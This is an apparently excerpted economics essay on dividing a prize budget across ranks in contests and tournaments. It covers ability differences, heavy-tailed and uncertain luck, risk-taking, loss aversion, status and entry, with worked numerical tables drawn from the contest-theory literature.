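With geometric prizes, a small λ helps because it creates a useful second prize and wastes little on third place. At λ = 0.5, the waste on third place is larger than the gain from the second prize.

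The second prize also works only if someone can challenge Bob for it. If Cara's cost is c times Bob's, moving a unit of prize money from first place to second changes total effort by

−1 + 3/(2c) + 1/(2c²).

This is positive if c is below about 1.78. With prizes of 70, 30 and 0, total effort is 68 if c = 1.2 but 46 if c = 2, which is less than under winner-takes-all. So several prizes raise total effort when a favourite is far ahead of a closely matched group, but not when the contestants are all far apart in ability.

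These figures are for an extreme favourite. Xiao's 2018 paper on two different prizes numerically computes the best split for three or more contestants with any known, unequal abilities. *Allocation of Prizes in Asymmetric Allpay Auctions*, by Cohen and Sela, compares one prize with several when contestants have different known valuations.

Schools face a related choice when they decide whether to group pupils by ability. Xiao finds that mixed classrooms get more effort from pupils than grouped ones if and only if the prizes are convex enough, meaning that the gaps between prizes grow quickly enough towards the top of the ranking. With geometric prizes, this requires a low enough λ.

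### Who tries harder, the strong or the weak?

In the models so far, abler contestants have lower costs of effort, and on average they try harder than weaker ones, even under loser-gets-nothing. In Moldovanu and Sela's example with linear costs, the ablest contestants choose an effort of 0.61 under that rule, and someone with a cost of 0.9 chooses 0.19.

Giebe and Gürtler (2024), in *Player strength and effort in contests*, model strength differently. Everyone has the same cost of effort, but a stronger contestant tends to perform better at any given effort. Someone with this advantage can use it to win more often, or can save effort and still do well. In a noisy tournament with at least three contestants, the prizes determine who tries harder:

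| Prizes | Who tries harder |
|---|---|
| Winner-takes-all | Stronger contestants |
| Loser-gets-nothing | Weaker contestants |
| Several identical prizes | Sometimes those of middling strength |
| Equal prize gaps | Depends on the shape of the luck distributions |

Contestants try hardest when a little more effort is most likely to change their prize. Suppose that in a ratio-form contest, at equal efforts, one strong contestant wins half the time and two weaker ones each win a quarter of the time. A 1 per cent increase in effort (with r = 1) raises the strong contestant's chance of winning by 0.25 percentage points, and a weaker contestant's by 0.19. But it reduces the strong contestant's chance of coming last by only 0.19 percentage points, compared with 0.28 for a weaker one. The strong contestant rarely comes last, so loser-gets-nothing gives them less reason to try.

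With only two contestants, finishing first is the same as avoiding last place. Giebe and Gürtler cite an earlier result that both contestants then choose the same effort, no matter how much their strengths differ.

An organiser may therefore care about who makes the effort as well as the total amount. The organiser of a research competition that will fund only the best project has reason to motivate the strongest contestants. A firm whose employees handle sensitive data may worry more about mistakes by the weakest, which is a reason to penalise last place instead of rewarding first.

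### Is it private information that favours winner-takes-all?

With linear costs, winner-takes-all is best when abilities are private, but several prizes can be better when abilities are known. An example suggests that this difference depends more on the mix of abilities than on whether they are private.

Suppose three contestants compete for a budget of 1. Each has a one in three chance of being strong, with a cost of 0.1 per unit of effort, and is otherwise weak, with a cost of 1. If they learn each other's abilities before choosing their efforts, total effort depends on how many of them are strong:

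| Strong contestants | Probability | Winner-takes-all | Loser-gets-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One | 44% | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Two | 22% | 10.00 | 0.70 |
| Three | 4% | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Average when abilities are known | | 3.13 | 1.26 |
| Average when abilities are private | | 3.33 | 1.33 |

Winner-takes-all draws far more effort on average in both cases. Loser-gets-nothing does better only when there is exactly one strong contestant. Two strong contestants compete fiercely for a single prize, but with two equal prizes, each only has to stay ahead of the weak contestant.

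Keeping abilities private raises average effort slightly under both rules, but it doesn't change which rule is better. The advice reverses when the favourite has no close rival. In this example, an organiser who must announce the prizes before knowing who will enter should therefore choose winner-takes-all, but one who knows that a single star will face two ordinary contestants should offer a second prize.

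## Effort when luck affects the ranking

In a noisy tournament, a contestant can try harder than a rival and still finish behind. A little more effort changes the ranking only if someone was just ahead, so the return on effort depends on how often luck produces near ties, and at which ranks. A different distribution of luck can therefore reverse the choice between winner-takes-all and loser-gets-nothing, even with the same contestants and effort costs.

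### How near ties determine effort

Suppose n equally able contestants all choose the same effort, so that luck alone decides the ranking. We can find what a little extra effort is worth to one of them, Ann, in three steps:

1. Suppose Ann's luck is x and she finishes in rank r + 1, behind r rivals. An extra effort of δ lifts her one place if the nearest of those rivals is less than δ ahead.
2. Each rival ahead of her has luck above x. The chance that a particular one is less than δ above x is about h(x)δ, where h is the hazard rate, the density of luck at x divided by the probability of luck above x. With r rivals ahead, the chance that she passes one is about r·h(x)·δ.
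3. Passing that rival wins her the prize gap between ranks r and r + 1. She is equally likely to finish in any rank, so we add up these gains over the ranks and divide by n.

In equilibrium, the gain from a little extra effort has to equal its cost:

c′(e) = (1/n) × [(v1 − v2)H₁ + 2(v2 − v3)H₂ + ... + (n − 1)(vₙ₋₁ − vₙ)Hₙ₋₁],

where Hᵣ is the average hazard rate at the luck of the contestant in rank r + 1. This is the same first-order condition as the one with β's in the introduction, rearranged by prize gap. It gives the equilibrium effort provided that luck varies enough for a pure equilibrium to exist.

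The multipliers 1, 2, ..., n − 1 also give the cost of each gap to the organiser, because everyone ranked above a gap receives it. With prizes of 40, 30, 20 and 10, each gap is 10, so the organiser spends 10 on the first gap, 20 on the second and 30 on the third. The other 40 is the 10 that each contestant receives whatever they do. In general, the amounts spent on the gaps add up to V − n·vn, and each unit spent on gap r adds Hᵣ/n to the return on effort.

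### Exponential luck

If luck follows an exponential distribution, the hazard rate is the same number h at every level of luck. Every Hᵣ then equals h, and the condition becomes

c′(e) = (h/n)(V − n·vn).

The division of the prize money affects effort only through the last prize. This is true here even when costs are convex, whereas in the all-pay contest between equals it is true only when costs are linear. For example, suppose four contestants compete for 100, an effort of e costs e²/2 and h = 0.04. Each chooses an effort of 1 under winner-takes-all, under loser-gets-nothing, and with prizes of 50, 33.3, 16.7 and 0. Geometric prizes with λ = 1/2 reduce effort to 0.73, and prizes of 40, 30, 20 and 10 reduce it to 0.60, because both pay the last rank.

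### Rising and falling hazard rates

For any other distribution, some gaps give a better return than others. Drugov and Ryvkin show in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* that the organiser should spend the whole budget on the gap with the highest Hᵣ, giving equal prizes to everyone above that gap and nothing to anyone below it. If the hazard rate rises with luck, the best gap is the one between first and second place, so winner-takes-all draws the most effort. If the hazard rate falls, the best gap is the one just above last place, so loser-gets-nothing draws the most effort.

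Luck that is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 100 has a rising hazard rate. With ten contestants, the average luck is 91 for first place, 82 for second, and so on down to 9 for last. The gaps between places are equal, so extra effort is as likely to pass someone at the top as at the bottom. But rewarding the step into first place takes only one prize, while rewarding the step out of last place takes nine, because everyone above last must get one. A race in which the best runs bunch up near a physical limit is probably similar.

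Sales of books or songs behave differently, since a few hits sell far more than everything else. A simple model is a Pareto distribution in which half of all draws exceed 2, a tenth exceed 10 and a hundredth exceed 100. With ten draws, the median for the highest is about 15 and for the second highest about 6, while the medians for the lowest two are 1.2 and 1.1. Working slightly harder is unlikely to move an author from second place to first, but it can often move one out of last place, so a prize for avoiding last place motivates more people than a prize for coming first.

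We can compare prize sequences for four contestants using the first-order condition. The table assumes that an effort of e costs e²/2 and gives effort as a percentage of the effort under winner-takes-all:

| Prizes | Bell-curve luck | Exponential luck | Pareto luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-takes-all | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Geometric, λ = 1/2 | 51 | 73 | 107 |
| Arithmetic: 40, 30, 20 and 10 | 33 | 60 | 100 |
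| Loser-gets-nothing | 33 | 100 | 200 |

With Pareto luck, the geometric sequence draws slightly more effort than winner-takes-all, even though it wastes more than a quarter of the budget. With bell-curve luck, loser-gets-nothing draws a third as much effort as winner-takes-all. The bell curve is symmetric, so near ties for first place are as common as near ties for last, but the organiser has to pay three people to reward avoiding last place.

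### Between the two extremes

Many heavy-tailed distributions have a hazard rate that first rises and then falls. An intermediate number of equal prizes is then often best. In one of Drugov and Ryvkin's examples with ten contestants, the chance of luck above x is 1/(1 + x²), and four or five equal prizes are best. If the chance is 1/(1 + x³), which makes very good luck rarer, three are best. For this kind of distribution, the best number of prizes never falls as more people enter, and it exceeds one if the tournament is large enough.

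If the distribution of luck is symmetric, fewer than half the contestants should get a prize, regardless of the hazard rate. Winner-takes-all is therefore best with up to four contestants. Rewarding most of the field makes sense only if the organiser believes that luck is skewed, with occasional very good results.

An organiser may also have to use a graduated prize list. For geometric prizes, Drugov and Ryvkin show that a lower λ always draws more effort if the logarithm of the density of luck is concave, as it is for the bell curve. With Pareto luck, a higher λ moves money towards the gaps between lower prizes but also raises the last prize, which is wasted. By the first-order condition, the best λ for ten contestants is about 0.70. With quadratic costs, effort is then 2.4 times as high as under winner-takes-all, but less than half as high as under loser-gets-nothing.

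Ryvkin and Drugov, in *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments*, find that adding contestants can reduce total effort when luck has heavy tails. With Pareto luck and quadratic costs, adding a third contestant reduces total effort by a quarter under winner-takes-all but raises it by an eighth under loser-gets-nothing.

An organiser who can observe performance may refuse to pay anyone below a minimum standard. *Tournaments with a Standard* (Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang, 2024) shows that the advice on prizes then stays much the same. Winner-takes-all is best if the hazard rate rises, and equal prizes for everyone who meets the standard are best if it falls. The best standard is at a peak of the distribution of performance, where a little extra effort is especially likely to decide whether a contestant passes.

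### How effort and luck combine

These results assume that performance is effort plus luck. But an author who works harder may raise sales by a percentage instead of by a fixed number of copies, in which case performance is effort times luck.

A contest that multiplies effort e by luck θ can be rewritten as one that adds their logarithms, because eθ > e′θ′ is the same condition as ln e + ln θ > ln e′ + ln θ′. In *When is a contest "additive"?*, Giebe and Gürtler (2026) point this out and prove that a contest can be rewritten as additive in this way exactly when the amount of luck that one more unit of effort can replace equals a function of effort times a function of luck, r(e)q(θ). In the multiplicative case, this amount is θ/e, so r(e) = 1/e and q(θ) = θ. Several standard production functions in economics meet this condition, but e + θ + eθ² does not.

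However, the translation also changes the distribution of luck, and with it the best prizes. Giebe and Gürtler show that what matters is whether the hazard rate times q(θ) rises or falls. With exponential luck, where every sequence with a zero last prize ties in the additive contest, the production function settles the matter:

- If performance is e × θ, then q rises with luck and winner-takes-all is best. Effort does more for people who are already lucky, and the rivals for first place are the lucky ones.
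- If performance is e + θ², then q falls with luck and loser-gets-nothing is best. A little effort makes up for a lot of bad luck but for hardly any good luck.

Changing the production function can also reverse the advice about heavy tails. Suppose the chance of luck above θ is e^(−√θ), where e is here the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The hazard rate, 1/(2√θ), falls as θ rises, so loser-gets-nothing is best if luck adds to effort. If luck multiplies effort, the relevant quantity is θ times the hazard rate, or √θ/2, which rises with θ, so winner-takes-all is best.

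Pareto luck is a borderline case. Its hazard rate is 1/θ, so if luck multiplies effort, θ times the hazard rate is constant and all prize sequences with a last prize of zero produce the same effort. This weakens the case for sharing prizes in markets for books, songs or apps, where success is very unequal but effort may well have a proportional effect. Before using heavy tails to justify sharing prizes, an organiser should find out whether extra work adds more to a hit than to a flop.

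### Prizes for an organiser who doesn't know the distribution of luck

An organiser often knows little about the distribution of luck, especially in a new kind of work. In *Robust Tournaments*, Drugov and Ryvkin look for the prizes that produce the most effort in the worst case. They assume that contestants are equally able and risk-neutral, and that the organiser knows only an upper limit on the entropy of luck.

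Entropy measures how thinly a distribution is spread. For a density f, it is the average of −ln f. Luck spread evenly over a range of 100 has an entropy of 4.6, and so does bell-curve luck with a standard deviation of about 24. Without a limit on entropy, luck could be so spread out that effort would hardly affect the ranking, and no prizes could guarantee anything. The limit still allows the distribution of luck to have almost any shape.

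We can think of the problem as a game between the organiser and an opponent, whom Drugov and Ryvkin call Nature. The organiser announces the prizes, and Nature then picks the distribution of luck that leads to the least effort. If the winner takes all the prize money, Nature makes near ties for first place rare. It spreads good luck over a wide range and concentrates bad luck in a narrow one, so that near ties occur mostly among contestants who are too far behind to win any money.

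The organiser's best defence against the worst-case distribution of luck is to reward near ties as evenly as possible at all levels of luck. Let g(z) be the weight that the prizes put on near ties at the luck level that exceeds a fraction z of all draws. In the worst case, the hazard rate is inversely proportional to g(z), and the guaranteed return on effort is proportional to the exponential of the average of ln g(z). The logarithm heavily penalises weights close to zero at any level of luck. The organiser therefore always wants a gap between first and second place, to protect incentives at the top, and a gap between the last two ranks, to protect them at the bottom. As a result, every rank except the last gets a prize, and the first prize is larger than all the others.

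With four contestants and a budget of 100, the robust prizes are 79.8, 10.1, 10.1 and 0. Second and third place receive the same prize because near ties at adjacent ranks involve overlapping levels of luck, so the large gap between first and second prize already protects the levels just below it. The entropy limit affects how much effort the organiser can guarantee but not the robust prizes, so the organiser can set them without knowing the limit.

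As the number of contestants grows, the robust prizes approach a harmonic sequence:

vᵣ = V/(n − 1) × [1/r + 1/(r + 1) + ... + 1/(n − 1)], with vₙ = 0.

This sequence spends the same amount, V/(n − 1), on every gap. In a very large tournament, someone at the boundary of the top fraction α receives −ln α times the average prize, which is 4.6 times the average at the top 1 per cent and 0.69 times the average in the middle of the ranking. The worst-case distribution of luck approaches an exponential distribution.

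The Gini coefficient of the robust prizes is 0.60 for four contestants and 0.55 for ten, and it approaches 1/2 as the number of contestants grows. The harmonic formula gives exactly 1/2 for any number of contestants, so the robust prizes are a little more unequal in small tournaments.

### How much winner-takes-all and geometric prizes lose in the worst case

Drugov and Ryvkin calculate how much guaranteed effort the organiser could lose by choosing winner-takes-all instead. With quadratic costs, the loss is at most 7.2 per cent with three contestants, 35.5 per cent with four and 98.9 per cent with ten. These are upper bounds because the distribution of luck that would be worst for winner-takes-all is too concentrated at the bottom to meet the model's condition for an equilibrium.

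We can use the same formula to see how well geometric prizes do. With ten contestants, the λ with the highest guarantee is about 0.64. For a budget of 100, the three sequences are:

| Rank | Robust | Harmonic | Geometric, λ = 0.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.4 | 31.4 | 36.4 |
| 2 | 12.4 | 20.3 | 23.3 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| 4 | 12.4 | 11.1 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 8.3 | 6.1 |
| 6 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 3.9 |
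| 7 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

The geometric sequence guarantees about 15 per cent less effort than the robust prizes, and the harmonic one about 4 per cent less, so an organiser who wants a simple rule loses little effort. But λ has to suit the number of contestants. With λ = 1/2, the loss is 27 per cent for ten contestants and 31 per cent for four, and the latter is almost as large as under winner-takes-all. The best λ for four contestants is about 0.21, with a loss of 8 per cent. In very large tournaments, the best λ is about 1 − 3.8/n, with a loss of about 19 per cent.

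The worst case may be far from the actual one, though. The next table gives effort for ten contestants with quadratic costs, again as a percentage of effort under winner-takes-all:

| Prizes | Bell-curve luck | Exponential luck | Pareto luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-takes-all | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Robust | 57 | 100 | 276 |
| Harmonic | 51 | 100 | 300 |
| Geometric, λ = 0.64 | 58 | 93 | 230 |
| Loser-gets-nothing | 11 | 100 | 500 |

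If luck follows a bell curve, robust prizes, which protect the organiser against the worst case, draw 43 per cent less effort than winner-takes-all would. An organiser with good records of past performance could estimate the hazard rate and avoid this loss. Robust prizes make more sense for an organiser who has no such records and would find very low effort disastrous.

In the large-tournament version, Drugov and Ryvkin get the same logarithmic prizes if the organiser knows only a limit on how far average luck exceeds the lowest possible luck, rather than a limit on entropy.

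### When contestants choose their own risk

So far, luck has been outside the contestants' control, but the builders at the Rainhill Trials chose how much to gamble. Cycloped was powered by a horse and was fairly predictable, while Novelty used a new design that could do extremely well or fail completely. Kim and colleagues model this by letting equally able contestants choose both their effort and how risky their performance is. A contestant who puts in effort x can choose any distribution of performance that averages x and never falls below zero, and a riskier distribution takes no extra effort.

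Suppose a contestant wants a performance of 1 or 9 with equal probability. They can toss a coin to decide between efforts of 1 and 9, or put in an effort of 5 and choose a risky design that adds or subtracts 4 with equal probability. If an effort of e costs e², the coin toss costs 41 on average and the risky design costs 25. If an effort of e costs √e, the coin toss costs 2 on average and the risky design costs about 2.24. Contestants choose the option with the lower cost, so the effective cost of performance is concave or linear, even if the cost of effort is convex.

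The earlier results for the all-pay contest between equals then apply to performance. If the cost of effort is concave, nobody gambles and winner-takes-all draws the most effort. If the cost is convex, everyone chooses one fixed effort and gambles with the design. The effective cost is then linear, so all prize sequences with a zero last prize draw the same effort.

We can also derive this tie directly. If the expected prize rose increasingly steeply over some range of performances, contestants would gamble between the two ends of that range. They stop only when the expected prize rises linearly with performance, up to the highest performance anyone achieves. An average performance of x brings an average prize of V/n, so each extra unit of performance adds V/(nx) to the expected prize. Equilibrium effort therefore satisfies c′(x) = V/(nx), so for a given V it does not depend on the individual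 prizes.

For three contestants, a budget of 1 and a cost of e², this gives:

| | Winner-takes-all | Loser-gets-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Average effort without gambling | 0.500 | 0.555 |
| Average effort with gambling | 0.408 | 0.408 |
| Expected best performance without gambling | 0.750 | 0.668 |
| Expected best performance with gambling | 0.735 | 0.551 |

When contestants can gamble, loser-gets-nothing no longer produces higher average effort than winner-takes-all. Gambling also lowers effort under both rules, because contestants can sometimes perform well without putting in high effort. Winner-takes-all still produces a better winning entry, since it encourages bigger gambles.

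Kim and colleagues prove that winner-takes-all also maximises average effort when costs switch once between concave and convex, in either direction. It is strictly better than other divisions if the switch comes within the range of efforts that contestants might use. They conjecture that it stays best with more switches and haven't found a counterexample. With fully convex costs, it only ties for the highest average effort.

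That tie makes the result sensitive to whether contestants have to pay to change their risk. If costs are convex and contestants pay even a little for extra risk, winner-takes-all becomes the worst of the sequences with a zero last prize, because it leads them to take the most risk, and loser-gets-nothing becomes the best. If they instead pay to reduce risk, as a manufacturer does to prevent faults, winner-takes-all is strictly best. Kim and colleagues note that paying to reduce risk fits production better, while paying for extra risk fits creative work, where a daring design may need more investment than a safe one.

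An organiser who dislikes unreliable results, or a firm that uses a contest to find its most able employee, may also prefer more equal prizes because they reduce risk-taking. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Fang and Noe (2022) in which contestants differ in ability and choose only how much risk to take. Less competitive promotion policies lead these contestants to take less risk, so the firm promotes more able people.

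## Risk, loss, status and entry as reasons to pay lower ranks

So far, we have assumed that contestants value a one in ten chance of $1,000 at exactly $100. Many people would rather have the $100 for certain. Some also fear disappointment, mind when others earn more than they do, or could enter a different contest instead. These factors can give an organiser a reason to share the prize money even when winner-takes-all would otherwise be best.

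### Risk aversion

A risk-averse person values each extra dollar less than the one before. Let u(v) be the value of a prize v to such a contestant. If effort has a separate cost c(e), the condition for equilibrium effort in a noisy tournament becomes

β1u(v1) + β2u(v2) + ... + βnu(vn) = c′(e),

where βr is again the amount by which a little extra effort raises the chance of finishing in rank r. Drugov and Ryvkin (2021), in *Optimal prizes in tournaments under nonseparable preferences*, use this condition to find the best prizes. A rank with a negative β should get nothing. If the β's fall from each rank to the next, the organiser should divide the money so that one more dollar adds the same amount of effort at every rank that gets a prize.

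For example, suppose ten contestants compete for 100, luck follows the bell curve, u(v) = √v and an effort of e costs e²/2. With bell-curve luck, βr is proportional to the average luck of whoever finishes in rank r, and the best prizes are proportional to the squares of the positive β's. They are 59.8, 25.3, 10.9, 3.6 and 0.4, with nothing for the bottom five. The table gives effort as a percentage of effort under winner-takes-all:

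| Prizes | Risk-neutral contestants | Risk-averse contestants |
|---|---|---|
| Winner-takes-all | 100 | 100 |
| 59.8, 25.3, 10.9, 3.6 and 0.4 | 82 | 129 |
| Geometric, λ = 0.28 | 88 | 126 |
| Geometric, λ = 1/2 | 73 | 114 |
| Loser-gets-nothing | 11 | 33 |

The best λ for geometric prizes rises here from 0 to about 0.28, and effort is then only 2.5 per cent below the maximum.

Krishna and Morgan (1998), in *The winner-take-all principle in small tournaments*, proved that winner-takes-all is best for up to three contestants, even if they are risk-averse, when the budget is fixed and luck is symmetric with a single peak. With three contestants, extra effort raises the chance of finishing first by as much as it lowers the chance of finishing last. The chance of finishing second doesn't change, so a second prize adds no incentive. Drugov and Ryvkin show that the single peak is unnecessary. With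 four contestants, winner-takes-all may no longer be best. In the example with bell-curve luck and u(v) = √v, the best prizes for four contestants are 92.3 and 7.7, though they raise effort by only 4 per cent.

Whether the prizes should fall at every rank depends on how luck is distributed. If the logarithm of its density is strictly concave, as for the bell curve, the β's fall from each rank to the next, and so do the best prizes until they reach zero. With heavy-tailed luck, the β's can rise over some ranks. The organiser would then like to pay a lower rank more than a higher one. Since this isn't permitted, the best alternative is to pay those ranks the same, so the prizes fall in steps.

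The best prize sequence depends on how luck is distributed. If luck is equally likely to take any value in a range, only β1 is positive, so winner-takes-all is best however risk-averse the contestants are. If luck is exponential, every rank except the last has the same β. All sequences with a zero last prize are then equally good for risk-neutral contestants, but even slight risk aversion makes loser-gets-nothing strictly best.

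In all these cases the last prize is zero, because extra effort always makes last place less likely. This can change if money affects how unpleasant effort is. Suppose contestants give up paid work to train. Losing those wages hurts more if they also win nothing, so a prize for last place makes them more willing to train. Drugov and Ryvkin find that paying every rank can then be best. They also find that greater risk aversion no longer always favours more equal prizes.

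The best division of prizes also depends on whether contestants are prudent, meaning that they save more when future income becomes riskier. In *Optimality of Winner-Take-All Contests*, Liu and Treich (2021) find that a contest with a bottom prize can draw more effort than winner-takes-all if contestants are both risk-averse and prudent. Akerlof and Holden (2012) also let the organiser choose the budget, as long as the contest is worth entering. According to Drugov and Ryvkin, the pattern of the best prizes in that model depends on risk aversion and prudence, with no general condition for when winner-takes-all is best.

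### Loss aversion

Loss-averse people feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Ryvkin and Wu assume that contestants compare the prize they get with the prizes they could have expected at their chosen effort. Suppose Ann gets b for certain and an additional d with probability P. Her valuation is

b + [P − θP(1 − P)]d.

Without the θ term, this is her average prize. She also compares her result with the one she might have had, so winning d pleases her and losing disappoints her. The pleasure and the disappointment both have an average size of P(1 − P)d, but the disappointment counts for more, and θ measures the difference in weight. If Ann gives these feelings the same weight as money and feels losses twice as strongly as gains, θ is 1.

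The threshold θ = 1 comes from the case where Ann is unlikely to win. If P is close to zero, P(1 − P) is almost the same as P, so the expression in brackets is about (1 − θ)P. A small chance of winning is therefore better than none when θ is below 1, but when θ is above 1 the likely disappointment outweighs the chance of a prize. With θ = 2, a 25 per cent chance of winning 100 is worth −12.5 to Ann, and she needs at least a 50 per cent chance to want to take part.

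In an all-pay contest between equals with θ up to 1, everyone enters, and loser-gets-nothing draws the most spending on effort. With three contestants, a budget of 1 and θ = 1, average spending is 0.267 under loser-gets-nothing and 0.200 under winner-takes-all. Without loss aversion, it is 0.333 under both rules. Geometric prizes with λ = 1/2 draw only 0.133 when θ = 1. Loss aversion reduces spending more under winner-takes-all because disappointment is proportional to the prize, and the single prize is twice as large as each prize under loser-gets-nothing.

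Ryvkin and Wu's organiser doesn't know the contestants' costs, only that they are convex and that effort meets a minimum standard of average productivity. The organiser wants the highest guaranteed effort. For θ up to 1, the argument has three steps:

1. Costs might be linear, in which case effort is proportional to spending. No prizes can therefore guarantee more effort than loser-gets-nothing draws with linear costs.
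2. Under loser-gets-nothing with three or more contestants, nobody spends more than half the budget. At such low spending, linear costs are the least productive costs that meet the standard.
3. Loser-gets-nothing therefore draws at least this much effort whatever the costs are, so no other prizes have a higher guarantee.

This extends Fang and colleagues' result for convex costs to an organiser who doesn't know the costs. It differs from the robust prizes for unknown luck, which have a larger first prize.

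If θ is above 1, the best sequence still has equal prizes for everyone except the last, but the last prize is now positive. It equals m/(n − 1 + nm) of the budget, where m = (θ − 1)²/(4θ). For four contestants and a budget of 100, Ryvkin and Wu's formulas give:

| θ | Top three prizes | Last prize | Chance that each contestant enters | Guaranteed effort (θ = 0 is 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 | 0 | 100% | 100 |
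| 1 | 33.3 | 0 | 100% | 86 |
| 2 | 32.1 | 3.6 | 91% | 75 |
| 3 | 30.8 | 7.7 | 87% | 69 |
| 5 | 29.0 | 12.9 | 84% | 63 |

The last prize is just large enough to offset the worst disappointment. With θ = 2, the prize gap is 28.6 and the lowest possible value of the expression in brackets is −1/8, so the worst disappointment is −3.6. A larger last prize would attract more entrants but leave less money to reward effort.

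As θ grows without limit, the prizes approach equal division, but guaranteed effort falls only to about 51. Contestants still try because they care so much about avoiding a smaller prize, even when the difference is tiny.

The guarantee is weaker when θ is above 1, because the contest can then have several equilibria and Ryvkin and Wu assume that contestants play the one with the most effort. The model also leaves out luck and differences in ability.

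According to Ryvkin and Wu, Fu, Wang and Zhu (2021) find that the best prizes in ratio-form contests become more equal as loss aversion increases, although they consider only fairly weak loss aversion. Ryvkin and Wu's formula helps to explain why the prizes become more equal. In a symmetric equilibrium, each of n contestants has a chance of r/n of finishing in rank r or better, and loss aversion multiplies the incentive from the prize gap below rank r by 1 − θ + 2θr/n. With four contestants and θ = 0.5, the multipliers are 0.75 for the top gap, 1 for the middle one and 1.25 for the bottom one. By this calculation, two equal prizes draw more effort from four contestants than one prize does when θ exceeds 4/9.

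### Status

Contestants may also care about their position for its own sake. *Contests for Status* (Moldovanu, Sela and Shi, 2007) adds this concern to the private-ability contest with linear costs. The organiser divides the ranking into status classes, such as job titles. Each contestant's status is the number of people in lower classes minus the number in higher ones, so total status is always zero.

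The top class should always contain one person. If the hazard rate of the distribution of abilities rises, every other contestant should have a class of their own too. For example, with four contestants whose abilities are uniform between 0 and 1, total effort is 4.0 with four classes, 3.2 with two classes of two, and 2.4 if only the winner has a title. If high ability is rare enough, however, everyone except the winner should share one class.

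When luck affects the result, it can be better to put more than one person in the top status class. In a ratio-form contest between five equally able people with two classes, effort is highest when three people are in the top class. Titles cost the organiser nothing, so awarding only one saves no money.

When status comes from prize money, contestants must be paid different amounts to have different status. In this version, contestants gain one unit for each person who earns less than they do and lose one for each person who earns more, and they can leave if the contest isn't worthwhile. Moldovanu and colleagues prove that if the budget V exceeds the number of contestants n, total effort is highest when the winner gets V − (n − 1) and everyone else gets 1. This is a winner-takes-surplus sequence, which Dietzenbacher and Kondratev derive from axioms.

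With five contestants and a budget of 20, the prizes are 16, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Each loser has one person above them, and a prize of 1 just offsets that loss of status. The winner gets 15 more in money and 5 more in status than a loser. This total advantage of 20 is the same as a single prize of 20 would give among people who don't care about status. If all five prizes were different, the last-placed contestant would have four people above them and need a prize of 4. The other four prizes would have to be larger than that, so the total would exceed 20.

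If the organiser chose two winners, each of the three losers would need 2, leaving 7 for each winner. If abilities are uniform, total effort would fall from 13.3 to 10.

The result applies only if contestants can leave and money is the sole source of status. If the budget is no larger than the number of contestants, restricting entry is best. Moldovanu and colleagues think status in real organisations depends only partly on pay, which would help explain why firms have so many job titles.

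### Contests that compete for entrants

Contestants who can choose between contests may avoid one in which they would have to work hard for little expected reward. Azmat and Möller (2009), in *Competition among contests*, study organisers who compete for contestants. In their model, the organisers of two contests with equal budgets announce their prizes, and equally able people then choose one contest without knowing the others' choices.

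If the organisers want as many entrants as possible, the best prizes depend on how sensitive the ranking is to effort. In an all-pay contest between equals, an entrant's expected payoff equals the prize for last place among those who turn up. Under winner-takes-all, they therefore gain only if nobody else enters. With seven potential entrants and a budget of 100, suppose each of Ann's six rivals is equally likely to choose either contest. Her expected payoff from entering is:

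| Prizes | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Winner-takes-all | 1.6 |
| Geometric, λ = 1/2 | 9.0 |
| Equal division | 14.3 |
| Four equal prizes | 16.4 |
| Five equal prizes | 17.8 |

The working-paper version, Azmat and Möller's *Competition amongst Contests*, concludes that both organisers will offer four equal prizes in this case. But under its payoff formula, an organiser could attract more people by adding a fifth prize.

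If the ranking is pure luck, nobody makes any effort, and winner-takes-all attracts the most entrants. This is because the organiser in the model keeps unclaimed prizes, so entrants prefer the money to be in the first prize, which someone always collects. If the organiser paid out the whole budget regardless of how many people entered, risk-neutral entrants wouldn't mind how it was divided.

Between these extremes, if the organisers of a ratio-form contest can offer at most two prizes, two equal prizes attract more people than a single prize when r is above 0.86 with three potential entrants, or above 0.12 with seven.

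In this model, winner-takes-all is still best for organisers who want the most total effort. Suppose three people choose between a contest with one prize of 100 and another with two prizes of 50, both with r = 1. The two-prize contest attracts slightly more people on average, 1.55 compared with 1.45. But its total effort is only 5.8, compared with 25.6 in the single-prize contest, because two people competing for two equal prizes have no reason to try. Allowing the contests to have different budgets doesn't change this conclusion.

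For organisers who want to attract entrants, the best division of prizes also depends on competition between contests. An earlier draft of *Competition amongst Contests* notes that the organiser of a single contest would choose equal division, because the weakest entrants are the hardest to persuade and they prefer equal prizes. If organisers compete only for people above some level of skill, a limited number of equal top prizes is best.

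Prizes also affect who enters. In *The Distribution of Talent Across Contests* (Azmat and Möller, 2018), people choose between contests with a few large prizes and contests with more, smaller ones. Able contestants make a profit only if there are fewer able rivals than prizes. They therefore prefer a single large prize when they expect weak opposition and several smaller ones when they expect strong opposition.

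For example, suppose half of all contests offer one prize of 100, the other half offer two prizes of 50, and every contest has five places. According to Azmat and Möller's formula, all the able contestants choose the single prize if they make up less than about 8 per cent of the population. At 20 per cent, they split evenly between the two types. At 30 per cent, only 44 per cent of them choose the single prize, so the contests with the largest prize no longer attract the most talent.

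The 2009 model gives a different result for three people who each have an even chance of being able or less able. Able people choose a contest with a single prize over one with two half-sized prizes 61 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for less able people. In that model a contest may attract only one person, who then wins the whole prize without effort, whereas every contest in the 2018 model is full.

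### Inducement and fairness

In these arguments, equal prizes serve to insure contestants or to induce them to enter and work, so an organiser should share only as much as that purpose requires. In the example with ten risk-averse contestants, the prizes that draw the most effort give the bottom five nothing, and the average value of a contestant's prize is 1.86. Equal division raises that average to 3.16, so an organiser who cared only about insuring contestants would choose it.

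The fairness argument for equal division doesn't depend on how contestants respond to the prizes. An egalitarian has no reason to change the division when contestants become less afraid of risk or their other options get worse. Nor would an egalitarian necessarily be satisfied with Ryvkin and Wu's prizes for strongly loss-averse people, since those who stay out of the contest get nothing.

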